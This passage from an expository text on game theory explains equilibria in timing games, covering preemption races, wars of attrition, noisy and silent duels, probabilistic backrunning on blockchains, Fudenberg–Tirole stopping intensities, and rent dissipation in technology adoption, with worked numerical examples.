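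Let G(t) be the probability that the rival moves by time t. A player who plans to move at t gets the follower payoff if the rival moves earlier and the leader payoff otherwise. The plan is therefore worth

∫F dG + (1 − G(t))L(t)

The integral covers all dates before t and weights the follower payoff at each date by the probability that the rival moves then. For the player to be indifferent between dates, this sum must stay constant as t changes. Setting its rate of change to zero gives

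(1 − G)L′ = G′(L − F)

where L′ is the rate at which the leader payoff rises and G′ is the density of the rival's date. Dividing both sides by (1 − G)(L − F) gives the rival's hazard rate:

G′/(1 − G) = L′/(L − F)

A player who waits a moment longer gains the growth in the prize but risks losing the difference between the leader's and the follower's payoffs if the rival moves in that moment. At this hazard rate, the gain equals the expected loss.

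In the running example, the prize grows at a rate of 1. A player who is forestalled at time 0.5 loses 0.25, so the rival's hazard rate must be 4. Over the next 0.01 units of time, the prize grows by 0.01, which matches the expected loss from a 4 per cent chance of losing 0.25. At time 0.75, the rival's hazard rate only has to be 2, because a player who is forestalled then loses more, 0.5.

Steg credits this condition to a 1992 paper by Kenneth Hendricks and Charles Wilson. Hendricks's *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (1992) describes the same balance between the gain from delay and the expected loss from preemption, in a race where each firm slightly doubts that its rival can go first.

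The formula also covers the war of attrition. For the two animals competing over food, L′ is −1 and L − F is −10, which gives the hazard rate of 1/10 found earlier. If L′ and L − F have opposite signs, the formula gives a negative rate, so nobody randomises. In the running example, this happens before T1, when both players wait.

Players may also randomise only some of the time. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* analyses a case where two firms share a market with fluctuating revenue, and each hopes the other will leave. When revenue is low, each firm leaves at a rate that depends on its current losses. If revenue recovers somewhat, the firms stop randomising even though they are still losing money, because the chance of further recovery makes it worth staying. If revenue falls so far that even a monopolist would quit, both leave immediately.

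The payoffs are the same whether a player draws a date before the game or decides from moment to moment. Riedel and Steg cite a proof of this by Touzi and Vieille.

### Why the players cannot start at T1

In the running example, the required hazard rate is 1/(t − 1/4), which grows without limit as t approaches T1 from above. If the rival starts randomising at time a, the chance that they are still waiting at a later time t is

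(a − 1/4)/(t − 1/4)

A rival who starts at 0.26 has a 50 per cent chance of still waiting at 0.27 and a 10 per cent chance at 0.35. A rival who starts at 0.251 has only a 10 per cent chance of still waiting at 0.26. The closer the start is to T1, the more quickly the rival moves. From T1 itself, the integral of the hazard rate is infinite, so a collision is certain, as in the previous section.

Steg proves that the same thing happens in the technology adoption game. The follower payoff there does not fall over time, so L must rise at least as fast as the gap between L and F. The integral of L′/(L − F) is therefore at least the increase in the logarithm of the gap, which is infinite because the gap is zero at T1. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* points out that making the payoffs smoother does not change this. It also reports that Hendricks and Wilson, like Fudenberg and Tirole,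 traced the lack of an equilibrium to a rising leader payoff, which gives players a reason to wait.

Starting later avoids the infinite rate but creates a problem at time 1. If both players start at 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of reaching time 1 without having moved. A player who does so has passed up a prize of almost 1, so must expect a payoff of 1 at that point. But the players' combined payoff at time 1 is at most 1.25, reached when one takes the prize and the other follows. They cannot both expect 1, so at least one would rather move a little earlier.

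### A threat that costs nothing to make

Randomising does give an exact equilibrium if the game starts after T1 and only one player randomises. Suppose again that the players discover the prize when it is worth 0.8. A moves immediately. B plans to wait at that instant and, if A has not moved, to move at a random later time, with a hazard rate of 1/(t − 1/4). If both are still waiting at time 1, A moves and B does not.

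If A delays, the growth of the prize exactly offsets the risk that B moves first, so A's expected payoff is at most 0.8. B cannot gain by changing its plan either. Moving at 0.8 would cause a collision, and any later plan gives B the follower payoff of 0.25, because A has already moved. B loses nothing by threatening to randomise, since it never has to carry out the threat.

B's hazard rate only has to be at least L′/(L − F), because a higher rate would make delay worse for A and leave B's payoff unchanged. The rate must equal L′/(L − F) only when A is also randomising and so has to be indifferent.

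This gives the same payoffs as the turn-taking ε-equilibrium in the previous section, but neither player can gain even slightly by deviating. It still doesn't determine which player gets 0.8. It also cannot be extended back to a game that starts at time 0, because A would have to move at T1, and B would then need the infinite hazard rate to keep A from waiting.

### When both players can hold out

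To allow both players to randomise, suppose the game in the running example stops at time 1 and each player gets 1 if neither has moved by then. All other payoffs stay the same.

Suppose both players wait until time 0.5 and then move at the hazard rate 1/(t − 1/4). The chance that a player is still waiting at time t is then 1/(4t − 1), which falls to 1/3 at time 1. The table shows the value of each plan against a rival who randomises this way.

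| Plan | Chance that the rival moves first | Contribution from following | Contribution from leading or holding out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Move at 0.6 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
| Move at 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Move at 0.9 | 0.615 | 0.154 | 0.346 | 0.5 |
| Hold out to time 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

The payoff in the last row is (2/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1) = 1/2. Moving before time 0.5 would give a payoff of less than 0.5, so neither player can gain by changing plans. Both players hold out to the end in one game in nine.

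The players could start randomising at any other time after T1, and each would then expect the value of the prize at that time. If they start at 0.3, each expects 0.3, and both hold out in only one game in 225. Each player is willing to move early only because the other might, so they could also both wait and get 1 each. The randomising equilibria therefore waste value that the players could have had without agreeing to share the prize.

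The reward for holding out must be exactly right. At 0.9, holding out would be worth about 0.47 against the same rival, so a player would do better to move just before time 1. At 1.2, it would be worth about 0.57, and neither player would want to move earlier. Steg proves more generally that if players who randomise may still be waiting when the stretch ends, their expected payoff at that point must equal the highest leader payoff they could have had during the stretch.

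These equilibria also disappear if the players can move only at dates on a grid. Suppose the last date for a move is 0.9. If the rival waits, waiting gives 1 and moving gives 0.9. If the rival moves, waiting gives 0.25 and moving causes a collision. So neither player moves at 0.9. At 0.8, neither has to fear being preempted at the next date, so both wait there too. The same reasoning works back to the start on any grid, however fine. In continuous time, this reasoning has no last date to start from, and each player can always fear that the rival will move a moment later.

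On a very fine grid, a player loses very little by following the randomised plan, so the plans remain an ε-equilibrium. As with late entry in Calford and Oprea's market game, the question is whether to take them seriously as a prediction.

### More equilibria in the technology adoption game

In the adoption game, the condition on the final payoff is much easier to meet when late joint adoption is an equilibrium, because the firms can choose the date at which adopting together gives each of them the same payoff as adopting first at the best earlier date.

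Steg uses this to construct equilibria that Fudenberg and Tirole left out of their classification, although their model allowed ordinary mixed strategies. The firms start randomising at a chosen date after T1 but before the early peak in the leader payoff, adopting at the hazard rate L′/(L − F). They stop randomising at the peak, because waiting no longer raises the payoff from leading. If neither has adopted by then, both wait until joint adoption is worth as much as that peak, and then adopt together.

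Suppose the follower payoff is 0.25, and the leader payoff equals the adoption time t until it peaks at 0.8. Suppose also that joint adoption later becomes worth 0.8. If the firms start randomising at 0.5, each has a 5/11 chance of still waiting when the peak arrives. A firm that plans to wait for joint adoption therefore expects (6/11 × 0.25) + (5/11 × 0.8) = 0.5, the same as it would get by adopting at 0.5.

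Steg's construction also works when the leader payoff L does not rise steadily. If L dips and recovers, the firms stop randomising until L passes its previous high. A firm has no reason to adopt during the dip, since it passed up a better opportunity earlier and expects another at least as good later.

There can thus be a range of outcomes between a race to T1 and an orderly joint adoption, depending on when the firms begin to fear preemption. But *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* notes that randomising where the firms could avoid preemption only lowers their payoffs. In the example, each firm expects 0.5 instead of the 0.8 it would get if both waited. The extra equilibria also depend on continuous time, since the only symmetric equilibrium on a fine time grid has the first adoption close to T1.

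### Duels in which the shots are heard

So far, each player has been able to see whether the rival has moved. A version of the one-bullet duel from the first section shows what changes when they cannot. The duellists may now fire at any time t between 0 and 1, and a shot at time t hits with probability t. A win still counts as 1, a loss as −1, and any other result as 0.

If the guns are noisy, a miss means certain defeat, because the other duellist can wait until time 1. A duellist who fires first at time t therefore wins with probability t and otherwise loses. This gives L(t) = 2t − 1 for that duellist and F(t) = 1 − 2t for the other. If both fire together, each is equally likely to win, so M = 0.

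L and F are equal at t = 1/2, and both duellists fire then. Firing earlier would give a negative payoff, and holding fire at 1/2 would give 0, the same as firing. If they got past 1/2 without firing, both would fire immediately, because firing together gives 0 and being second gives less than 0. The duel has a pure equilibrium because moving together is better than following after T1, as in the pot example.

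The rule also applies to duellists with different skills, who should both fire when their hit probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that at time t, A's hit probability is t and B's is t². If A fires first, A wins with probability t. If B fires first, A wins if B misses, with probability 1 − t². These probabilities are equal when t + t² = 1, at about t = 0.618, when A has a 62 per cent chance of hitting and B has a 38 per cent chance. Before that time, each would rather let the other fire first, and after it each would rather fire first.

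### Duels in which the shots are silent

In a silent duel with equal skills, neither duellist can respond to a miss, so each simply carries on with their own plan. A duellist who fires at x against a rival who fires at y gets:

- x − (1 − x)y = x − y + xy if x is earlier than y;
- (1 − y)x − y = x − y − xy if x is later than y.

Neither duellist can do well by committing to a fixed firing time. If the rival is sure to fire at 1/2, a duellist who fires just before then has an expected payoff of almost 1/4. If the rival is sure to fire at 1/3, waiting until time 1 gives an expected payoff of 1/3, because the rival misses two times in three. A duellist who plans to fire late gives the other a reason to fire slightly earlier, while one who fires early is likely to miss and leave the other free to wait for a certain hit.

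In equilibrium, each duellist draws a firing time between 1/3 and 1 from the density 1/(4t³). This density integrates to 1, because −1/(8t²) rises from −9/8 at t = 1/3 to −1/8 at t = 1. Early times are more likely, so each duellist has a 5/8 chance of firing before 1/2, although the average firing time is 1/2.

To check that every time in the range is equally good, take a duellist who fires at some x between 1/3 and 1. The rival's average time is 1/2, so the x − y part of the payoff averages x − 1/2. The other part is +xy when the rival is later and −xy when the rival is earlier. Multiplying the density by y gives 1/(4y²), whose integral is 1/(4x) − 1/4 over later times and 3/4 − 1/(4x) over earlier times. The difference is 1/(2x) − 1. Multiplying by x gives 1/2 − x, so the total payoff is

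(x − 1/2) + (1/2 − x) = 0

If x is less than 1/3, the rival always fires later and the payoff is x − 1/2 + x/2 = (3x − 1)/2, which is negative. So neither duellist can do better than 0.

Hiding the shots makes firing early less dangerous for the shooter, because the rival no longer knows to wait after a miss. It also gives each duellist a reason to fire just before the other, whenever the other plans to fire. In a silent duel, firing just before a rival's shot at time t is worth almost t², and firing just after it is worth about −t². In a noisy duel, the advantage of going first disappears at t = 1/2, so a duellist gains nothing by firing a moment sooner.

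This also explains why randomising can begin at time 1/3 at a finite rate. The payoff gap between firing just before and just after the rival is 2/9 at that time, so a density of 27/4 is enough to deter waiting. In the running example, the gap at T1 is zero, so no finite density would be enough.

### Traders who bet on an opportunity they cannot see

Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Timing Games: Probabilistic Backrunning and Spam*, study a trading contest with hidden moves and a cost for each attempt. The trading happens on blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers of transactions. A large trade can briefly push a price on one exchange out of line with prices elsewhere, and whoever places the next order can profit. This is called backrunning. The ledger's latest state becomes visible only after a delay, so traders who wait to see the opportunity may be too late. Traders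 therefore send orders without waiting, hoping that one will arrive just after the opportunity appears.

In the simplest version, an opportunity worth 1 appears at a random time between 0 and 1, with all times equally likely. Nobody sees when it appeared until time 1 has passed. Each order costs c, and the first order to arrive after the opportunity appears wins it. An order wins nothing if it arrives before the opportunity appears or after a rival has taken it.

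Suppose there are two traders and each order costs c, where c is at least 1/e (about 0.37). Each trader then sends at most one order. Neither sends one before time c, because the chance that the opportunity has already appeared is too small to justify the cost. From time c onwards, the probability that a trader has sent an order by time x is the natural logarithm of x/c.

The reasoning is similar to that for the hazard rate. A trader who waits a little longer can also catch an opportunity that appears in the meantime, a gain equal to the length of the delay. But if the rival's order arrives during the delay, it takes any opportunity that appeared before it, and the chance that there was one is about x. The gain equals the expected loss only if the density of the rival's order at time x is 1/x. Integrating this density from time c gives the logarithm. The condition applies to the density rather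 than the hazard rate because a trader cannot see whether the rival has already sent an order.

If an order costs 0.5, each trader sends one with a probability of about 69 per cent and otherwise stays out. An order sent at 0.5 arrives before any order from the rival and has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which just covers its cost. An order sent at time 1 is certain to arrive after the opportunity appears, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival has already taken it. Sending an order at any time in between also yields an expected profit of zero, because a trader who sometimes stays out must expect to do no better by sending an order.

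When orders are cheaper, a trader may send several. Mazorra and colleagues prove that, with two or more traders and any cost between 0 and 1, the game still has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and every trader's expected profit is still zero. Arrival times need not be equally likely, as long as the opportunity has some chance of appearing in every part of the interval and zero chance of appearing at any single instant.

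In this equilibrium, each trader randomises only the time of the first order. A fixed rule then determines the times of all the other orders, which come later if the first one does. With two traders and a cost c of 0.1, the first order comes between 0.1 and about 0.27. Sending orders at a constant hazard rate would not work, because it would sometimes put two orders less than c apart. When all times are equally likely, the second of those orders would have too little chance of catching anything new to cover its cost.

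One order at time 1 would be enough to catch the opportunity, yet the traders send many more. If each order costs 0.05, they send between 19 and 20 on average, however many traders take part, so their combined fees are at least 95 per cent of the opportunity's value. In Mazorra and colleagues' calculations for this cost, the total falls slightly as more traders join. The operator that puts the transactions in order may collect the fees, so the traders' losses need not all be losses to society. But the operator also has to process the redundant orders, which can delay or crowd out other users' transactions.

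## Randomising at a single instant

Players cannot produce a race that ends at T1 by spreading their probability of moving over an interval, because they would need an infinite hazard rate at T1. When time is divided into discrete dates, they come close to such a race by randomising afresh at each date. Fudenberg and Tirole extended this to continuous time by letting players randomise repeatedly at the same instant. Their addition is easiest to see in grab-the-dollar, where payoffs stay the same over time.

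### Grab-the-dollar on a fine grid

A player who grabs alone gets 1 and the other gets 0, but if both grab, each loses 1. In the symmetric equilibrium on a grid, each player grabs with probability 1/2 at every date, so each date has four equally likely results: A grabs alone, B grabs alone, both grab, or neither grabs. If neither grabs, they face the same situation at the next date. When the game ends, the other three results each have probability 1/3, so each player's expected payoff is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

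As the grid becomes finer, all of this happens at time 0, but no ordinary mixed strategies can reproduce the result in continuous time. For each of the three outcomes to have probability 1/3 at time 0, each player must grab then with probability 2/3. But if they choose independently with those probabilities, both grab with probability 4/9 and neither grabs with probability 1/9. A single draw by each player can't reproduce the grid's result because, on the grid, the players choose independently within each round but go on to another round only if both have waited.

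Ordinary strategies don't produce a different symmetric equilibrium either. Rapsch (2025) outlines the reason in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*. Suppose each player grabs at time 0 with probability q.

- If q is 1, both players lose 1, and either would do better never to grab.
- If q is between 0 and 1, grabbing a moment after time 0 is better than grabbing at time 0, because the player is almost as likely to get the dollar and avoids the collision.
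- If q is 0, each player can get almost 1 by grabbing so early that the rival has almost certainly not moved. Both players would then have to expect a payoff of 1, but there is only one dollar.

### Adding an intensity

Fudenberg and Tirole add an intensity α(t) to the ordinary distribution over times in each player's plan. The intensity represents the probability of moving at each date near t on a very fine grid. In Riedel and Steg's version, it can be positive at t only if the distribution has the player moving by t with probability 1. The intensity then determines how the player moves at that instant. An intensity of 1 is an ordinary plan to move, and an intensity of 1/2 is a plan to toss a coin as many times as necessary.

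When both players have a positive intensity at time t, the outcome is that of an endless series of rounds, all at the same clock time. In each round, each player moves with probability α, and the rounds stop as soon as somebody moves. With the same intensity for both players, a round has these results:

- a given player moves alone with probability α(1 − α);
- both move with probability α²;
- neither moves with probability (1 − α)², and another round follows.

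A round therefore ends the game with probability 1 − (1 − α)², which equals α(2 − α). Dividing the first two probabilities by this one gives the final outcome:

chance that a given player leads alone = (1 − α)/(2 − α)

chance of a collision = α/(2 − α)

With α = 1/2, both are 1/3, as on the grid. The number of rounds has no limit, but at this intensity the average is only 4/3.

If A has intensity a and B has intensity b, the same calculation shows that A leads alone with probability a(1 − b)/(a + b − ab) and that the two collide with probability ab/(a + b − ab).

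### Finding the equilibrium intensity

Suppose L is greater than F and F is greater than M at time t, and the rival moves with probability α in every round. A player who always waits gets F, because the rival will move sooner or later. A player who moves in the first round gets L if the rival waits and M if the rival moves. The player is willing to randomise only if the two choices are equally good:

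(1 − α)L + αM = F

Solving for α gives

α = (L − F)/(L − M)

The grid formula for p, the probability of moving, gives the same result when V, the value of going on, equals F. On a fine grid, V is close to F except very near the deadline.

A player who is indifferent between moving and always waiting gets F either way. The leader payoff affects only how often the players collide. In the running example, α(t) = (t − 1/4)/t. The table shows what happens if the players first find the prize at different times.

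| Time when play starts | Intensity α | Chance that a given player leads alone | Chance of a collision | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.688 | 0.238 | 0.524 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.722 | 0.217 | 0.565 | 0.25 |

If they find the prize at 0.8, they destroy it more than half the time.

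### Why the race can now end at T1

The formulas for two separate intensities do not cover the first row of the table, because the intensity at T1 is 0 and they give 0/0. Fudenberg and Tirole instead use the limit from later times. As t falls towards T1, α and the chance of a collision both fall to 0, and each player's chance of leading rises to 1/2.

In *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs*, Thijssen (2012) explains the limit by imagining that each player moves with the same tiny probability in each round. If that probability is 0.001, a given player moves alone in about one round in a thousand, and both move in one round in a million. Somebody eventually moves, and the chance that both players move in that round is about one in two thousand.

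This also makes a player willing to move at T1. In the running example, B now has a positive intensity at every time after 0.25. If A waits even briefly past 0.25, B moves and A gets a payoff of 0.25. A gets the same payoff by moving at 0.25, so A has no reason to wait.

According to *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, any such device must let each player ensure that someone moves immediately, whatever the other player does, without making it certain that both move together. An intensity between 0 and 1 does this. If the running example starts at time 0, both players wait until 0.25, and then exactly one of them moves.

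### From fine grids to the limit

Fudenberg and Tirole justified the intensity as a limit of behaviour on ever finer time grids, but they illustrated this only with a simple grab-the-dollar game. Steg points out that they did not formally link their adoption model to its discrete-time versions. The missing link matters because the last period can strongly affect the equilibria of a discrete-time game, so a limit that works in one game may fail in another.

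Steg supplies the missing proof for any sequence of grids, evenly spaced or not, in which the longest gap between dates shrinks to zero. At any time when L exceeds F, the firms' payoffs in the symmetric equilibrium approach F as the grid becomes finer, and the probability of adopting at the next date approaches (L − F)/(L − M). The probability at any fixed number of dates ahead approaches the same value, so the rounds at a single instant can all use the same α. If play starts before T1, the payoffs approach L(T1), and each firm is equally likely to adopt first.

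The proof uses the fact that each step back in time multiplies the gap between V and F by 1 − p. Suppose V stayed strictly between F and L over some stretch of time, however fine the grid. Then p would stay above some positive number throughout the stretch. A fine enough grid would fit in so many steps that the gap would shrink to almost nothing, which contradicts the assumption. V also cannot stay at or above L, because shortly before the time when a follower would adopt immediately, leading is worth more than anything the firms can still expect from waiting.

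The theorem doesn't show how fine a grid has to be before the limit is a good approximation. In the running example, the payoffs converge quickly but the collisions disappear slowly. When play starts at time 0, the players collide in about 22 per cent of games with steps of 0.1, 8 per cent with steps of 0.01 and 0.9 per cent with steps of 0.0001. Once the steps are small, making collisions ten times rarer requires steps about 100 times shorter. The prediction that nobody collides at T1 therefore needs a much finer grid to be accurate than the prediction that each player gets 0.25.

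### Payoffs that move at random

In most applications, the value of moving depends on something uncertain, such as demand. Riedel and Steg extend the device to these cases by letting L, F and M follow random paths.

Riedel and Steg first have to decide where a subgame starts. In a game without uncertainty, a separate plan for every date is enough. With uncertainty, a firm may intend to invest when its profit first reaches some level, and we want to know what it would do if it failed to invest then. That moment could fall on any date, but the chance that it falls on one particular date is zero, so building a plan for it from plans for fixed dates would mean combining uncountably many events of probability zero. They therefore let a subgame start at any stopping time, which is a rule for picking a moment such that the players can always tell whether the moment has already come. "When profit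 first reaches 5" is a stopping time, but "the day before profit peaks" is not. A full strategy has a distribution and an intensity for every stopping time, and these must agree wherever two stopping times coincide.

One of their examples is a market that two firms can enter at a fixed cost, where profits follow a geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of random percentage changes. Suppose entry costs 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and profits have no trend and an annual volatility of about 22 per cent. Let x be the annual profit each firm would earn if both were in the market, and let a firm on its own earn 2x. For x up to 10, Riedel and Steg's formulas become

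L = 40x − 100 − 2x², F = x², M = 20x − 100

L and F are equal when x is 10/3, and a follower enters when x reaches 10. Between these levels, the equilibrium intensity is 3/2 − 5/x. If x starts below 10/3, both firms wait until it first reaches that level, and then exactly one enters. If the market opens when x is already 5, the intensity is 1/2, and both firms enter together one time in three. Each then gets 0, whereas a lone entrant would have got 50. At x = 10 the intensity reaches 1, because a follower would enter immediately anyway, so entering together does no harm.

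When the players have different payoffs, each player's intensity must make the other indifferent. In Riedel and Steg's example, an American and a European play grab-the-dollar. The European converts the dollar into euros at a changing exchange rate, and if both grab, each pays a fine of one unit of their own currency. If a dollar is worth 0.8 euros, the European's intensity is still 1/2, but the American's is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The European gets the dollar alone about 38 per cent of the time and the American about 31 per cent, even though the dollar is worth less to the European relative to the fine.

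Different payoffs also cause a problem at the moment preemption begins. Suppose A's follower payoff in the running example is 0.2 and B's is still 0.25. Preemption begins at 0.25, when B becomes willing to lead. The formula gives A an intensity of 0 and B an intensity of 0.2 at that moment, so B would lead for certain. B doesn't care who leads, but A would get 0.05 less by following than by leading. A would therefore rather move just before 0.25, and again there would be no best moment to do so. Riedel and Steg solve this by setting A's intensity to 1 and B's to 0 at that instant only, so A leads and both get 0.25.

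Fudenberg and Tirole's original rules don't allow this, because they require the intensity to change smoothly at the point where it becomes positive. Random payoffs are usually too jagged to meet this requirement, and Riedel and Steg drop it. If the chance of leading has no single limit at the critical instant, they use the average of its highest and lowest limiting values. In a symmetric game, this still gives each player a 1/2 chance of leading at the preemption point.

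Their general existence result covers games in which the leader payoff tends to rise and the payoffs change continuously. In these games, the players wait until both have a first-mover advantage. Sudden jumps in the payoffs can break this pattern. In one of Riedel and Steg's examples, firm 1 already has a good technology for a new product, and firm 2 will catch up at a random time. If the rate at which firm 2 catches up equals the interest rate, then for one choice of the other parameters, firm 1 gets 2.5 by investing now, and firm 2 gets 1.2 by letting it do so. If both wait, preemption breaks out when firm 2 catches up, and each gets only the follower payoff, worth 0.6 today. So in one equilibrium firm 1 invests at once, although its leader payoff is still rising and firm 2 does not yet want to lead.

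*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* combines intensities with ordinary hazard rates to model games that can switch at random between attrition and preemption. Players use a hazard rate while each hopes the other will give in, and switch to intensities if conditions change so that both want to be first.

### Several moments at the same clock time

Rapsch objects that the intensity is an addition to the players' strategies rather than something they do. A player in a timing game can only wait or move, and Rapsch sees "no grounds for considering additional stopping intensities". The standard definition of a game is its extensive form, a full account of who can act at each point, what they know and what follows. Subgame perfection is defined for extensive forms, but Fudenberg and Tirole, like Riedel and Steg, assign payoffs directly to pairs of distributions and intensities.

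An extensive form is hard to write down in continuous time because complete plans may fail to determine what happens. Suppose two people each follow the rule "keep my light off if both lights have been off until now, and otherwise turn it on". Both lights could stay off for ever, or they could be off up to and including noon and on at every moment afterwards. The second outcome also follows the rule, because before any moment after noon there was an earlier one, also after noon, when the lights were already on. Rapsch proves that, in a broad class of games with random events, plans always determine a unique outcome only if every set of relevant dates has an earliest member. Dates on a grid meet this condition, but the moments after noon fail it because none of them is the earliest.

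Rapsch calls his general model of games with random events a stochastic extensive form. For continuous time he adds a relaxed version, in which each instant of clock time has its own sequence of further moments, so a player can react to a rival at the same clock time but one moment later. When a grid becomes finer, he places the rounds in this sequence to keep their order, so they don't collapse into one point.

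In his version of grab-the-dollar, a referee's whistle releases the dollar. Each player waits for the whistle and then grabs with probability 1/2 at each successive moment of that instant, using a private source of random numbers. This is an equilibrium, and the three outcomes again have probability 1/3 each. The probabilities now come from the players' actual moves, and the payoffs need no limit argument. Players can also change their plans between rounds, which Fudenberg and Tirole's device doesn't allow once the rounds have started.

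In the new framework, Rapsch proves the equilibrium property only for histories that do not depend on the rival's private random numbers. Using an independent random number for every instant would remove this restriction, but it would conflict with the conditions that make the strategies mathematically well defined. He leaves that problem open.

### Is the device artificial?

Firms cannot play an unlimited number of rounds in an instant. Thijssen calls Fudenberg and Tirole's equilibrium concept "rather complicated" and considers many of the assumptions later authors based on it ad hoc. Laraki and colleagues avoid the concept by accepting approximate equilibria.

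Steg's theorem is a good answer to the objection that the rounds are unreal, because it lets them represent decisions made in quick succession. This is reasonable if payoffs barely change between one opportunity to move and the next, but not if firms decide once a quarter in a market that changes every week.

Leaving the device out can also hide a gap in the argument. Riedel and Steg criticise several applied papers in which one firm invests at the start of the preemption region and the other plans to invest much later, because that plan gives the first firm no reason to hurry. The first firm invests early only if its rival would otherwise invest immediately, and the intensities describe how the rival could do that without making simultaneous investment certain.

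Thijssen responds by modelling the rounds explicitly. Following Dutta and Rustichini, he divides time into "process time", in which market conditions change, and "coordination time", in which the players repeatedly play grab-the-dollar while conditions stay fixed. Inside the preemption region, the repeated game has only one equilibrium in which both players randomise, and it gives the same intensities and follower payoffs as before.

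His results also depend heavily on having time for these rounds. Suppose there is no time, and players who move together get less than a follower. If one firm's best time to lead comes before the other wants to preempt it, that firm can move at its best time. If both want to preempt earlier than that, Thijssen finds no equilibrium in which either firm moves inside the preemption region. He concludes that fast-moving markets may create less pressure to preempt, because no firm will risk a collision. That is plausible, but the lack of an equilibrium is weak support for it, because it doesn't show what the firms would do instead.

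## How much of the value of waiting is lost

Fudenberg and Tirole's model of an adoption race can be used to calculate the loss from preemption. In the model, the cost of a technology falls over time, and the first adopter earns extra profit until the second adopts.

### The payoffs in an example

Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent, so that 1 received at time t is worth z = e^(−0.1t) today. The technology costs 20 at the start and gets 10 per cent cheaper each year, so at time t it costs 20z, which has a present value of 20z². A firm earns 2 a year while it is the only adopter and 1 a year once both have adopted. A firm that has not adopted earns 0.

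A firm whose rival has already adopted can look forward to 1 a year from whatever date it chooses, which is worth 10z today. Its payoff is

10z − 20z²

The follower's payoff is highest at z = 1/4, or about 13.9 years, where it equals 1.25. The follower's best date does not depend on when the leader adopted, so F is 1.25 for any first adoption before that date.

The leader earns 2 a year until 13.9 years and 1 a year afterwards. Its payoff is

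L = 20(z − 1/4) + 10(1/4) − 20z² = 20z − 20z² − 2.5

L peaks at z = 1/2, or about 6.9 years, where it equals 2.5. It equals 1.25 at z = 3/4 and z = 1/4. The first is the preemption point T1, at about 2.9 years, and the second is the follower's own date, when the two roles become the same.

| First adoption (years) | Cost at that date | Leader payoff L | Follower payoff F | Joint payoff M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
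| 0 | 20 | −2.50 | 1.25 | −10.00 |
| 2.9 | 15 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| 5.1 | 12 | 2.30 | 1.25 | −1.20 |
| 6.9 | 10 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 7 | 2.05 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 13.9 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

### Firms that fix their dates in advance

In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), each firm weighs the profit it gives up by waiting against the falling cost of adoption, and commits to an adoption date at the outset. Under these assumptions, one firm in the example adopts at 6.9 years and earns 2.5, and the other adopts at 13.9 years and earns 1.25. The model doesn't determine which firm adopts first.

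The firm with the worse role does better to wait until 13.9 years, for a payoff of 1.25, than to jump ahead of its rival. If it adopts just before 6.9 years, its rival still adopts at 6.9 years, so the firm pays 10 for a lead that lasts only a moment and its payoff is about 0.

### Firms that can react

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms can change their plans. A firm that sees its rival adopt just before 6.9 years waits until 13.9 years to adopt, so adopting first gives the rival a seven-year lead and a payoff of almost 2.5.

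Each firm therefore has a reason to undercut any first adoption planned for a date when L exceeds F, and the undercutting stops only at 2.9 years. One firm adopts then, the other follows at 13.9 years, and both earn 1.25. This is rent equalisation. If the leader expected to earn more than the follower, the follower would have moved slightly earlier, and if the leader expected to earn less, it would have waited. (The intensity α(t) from the previous section is what lets exactly one firm adopt at T1.)

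By adopting at 2.9 years instead of 6.9, the leader gains revenue worth 5 today but pays 6.25 more for the technology. This net loss of 1.25 wipes out the entire advantage of being first. The follower adopts at the same date and earns the same amount in both models.

A single owner of both firms would do better still. Two adopters together earn no more than one, so the owner would adopt once, at 6.9 years, and earn 5. Reinganum's firms earn 3.75 between them, because the second adoption costs 1.25 and only moves profit from one firm to the other. Fudenberg and Tirole's firms earn 2.5, which is half of what the single owner would earn, and the race causes half of that loss.

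The firms would therefore welcome a way to commit to fixed entry dates, because one of them would gain and neither would lose. Sun, an economist at Soochow University in Taipei, lets firms choose whether to commit to a date, and finds that in a version with observable delay they end up playing the game with fixed dates.

The calculations so far leave out customers. Suppose the first adoption also gives customers a benefit worth 1 a year, which the second adoption does not change. The best date for the first adoption, for firms and customers together, is then 2.9 years, exactly when the race begins. If the benefit were larger, the first adoption would come too late even with the race. Preemption reliably reduces profit, but whether it reduces total value depends on how much of the technology's benefit the adopters collect.

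### What makes the loss larger or smaller

A bigger prize for the leader does not help the firms. If a sole adopter earned 2.4 a year instead of 2, a leader safe from preemption would earn 3.7 instead of 2.5. But the race would begin after half a year, and both firms would still earn 1.25, because all of the extra profit would go toward a higher price for the technology. This result holds only if neither firm wants to adopt at date 0. If a sole adopter earned more than 2.5 a year, leading would already be worth more than following at date 0, and the race could not begin any earlier.

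Riordan and Salant (1994) find an extreme case, in which firms can adopt ever newer technologies and compete fiercely on price. One firm makes all the adoptions, and the discounted value of its profits is zero. This need not happen when firms choose quantities instead of prices.

Differences between the firms matter much more than the size of the prize. Suppose firm B has to pay 10 per cent more than firm A at every date. B is then unwilling to lead before 4.2 years, so A can wait until then. A earns 2.23, compared with 1.25 against an equal rival and 2.73 if it faced no threat of preemption. B's small handicap therefore restores about two thirds of the value A would lose against an equal rival. Steg's *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* proves the general version, in which the stronger firm behaves like a monopolist that must invest by the time the weaker firm becomes willing to lead.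 Complete rent equalisation therefore applies only to firms that are very nearly identical.

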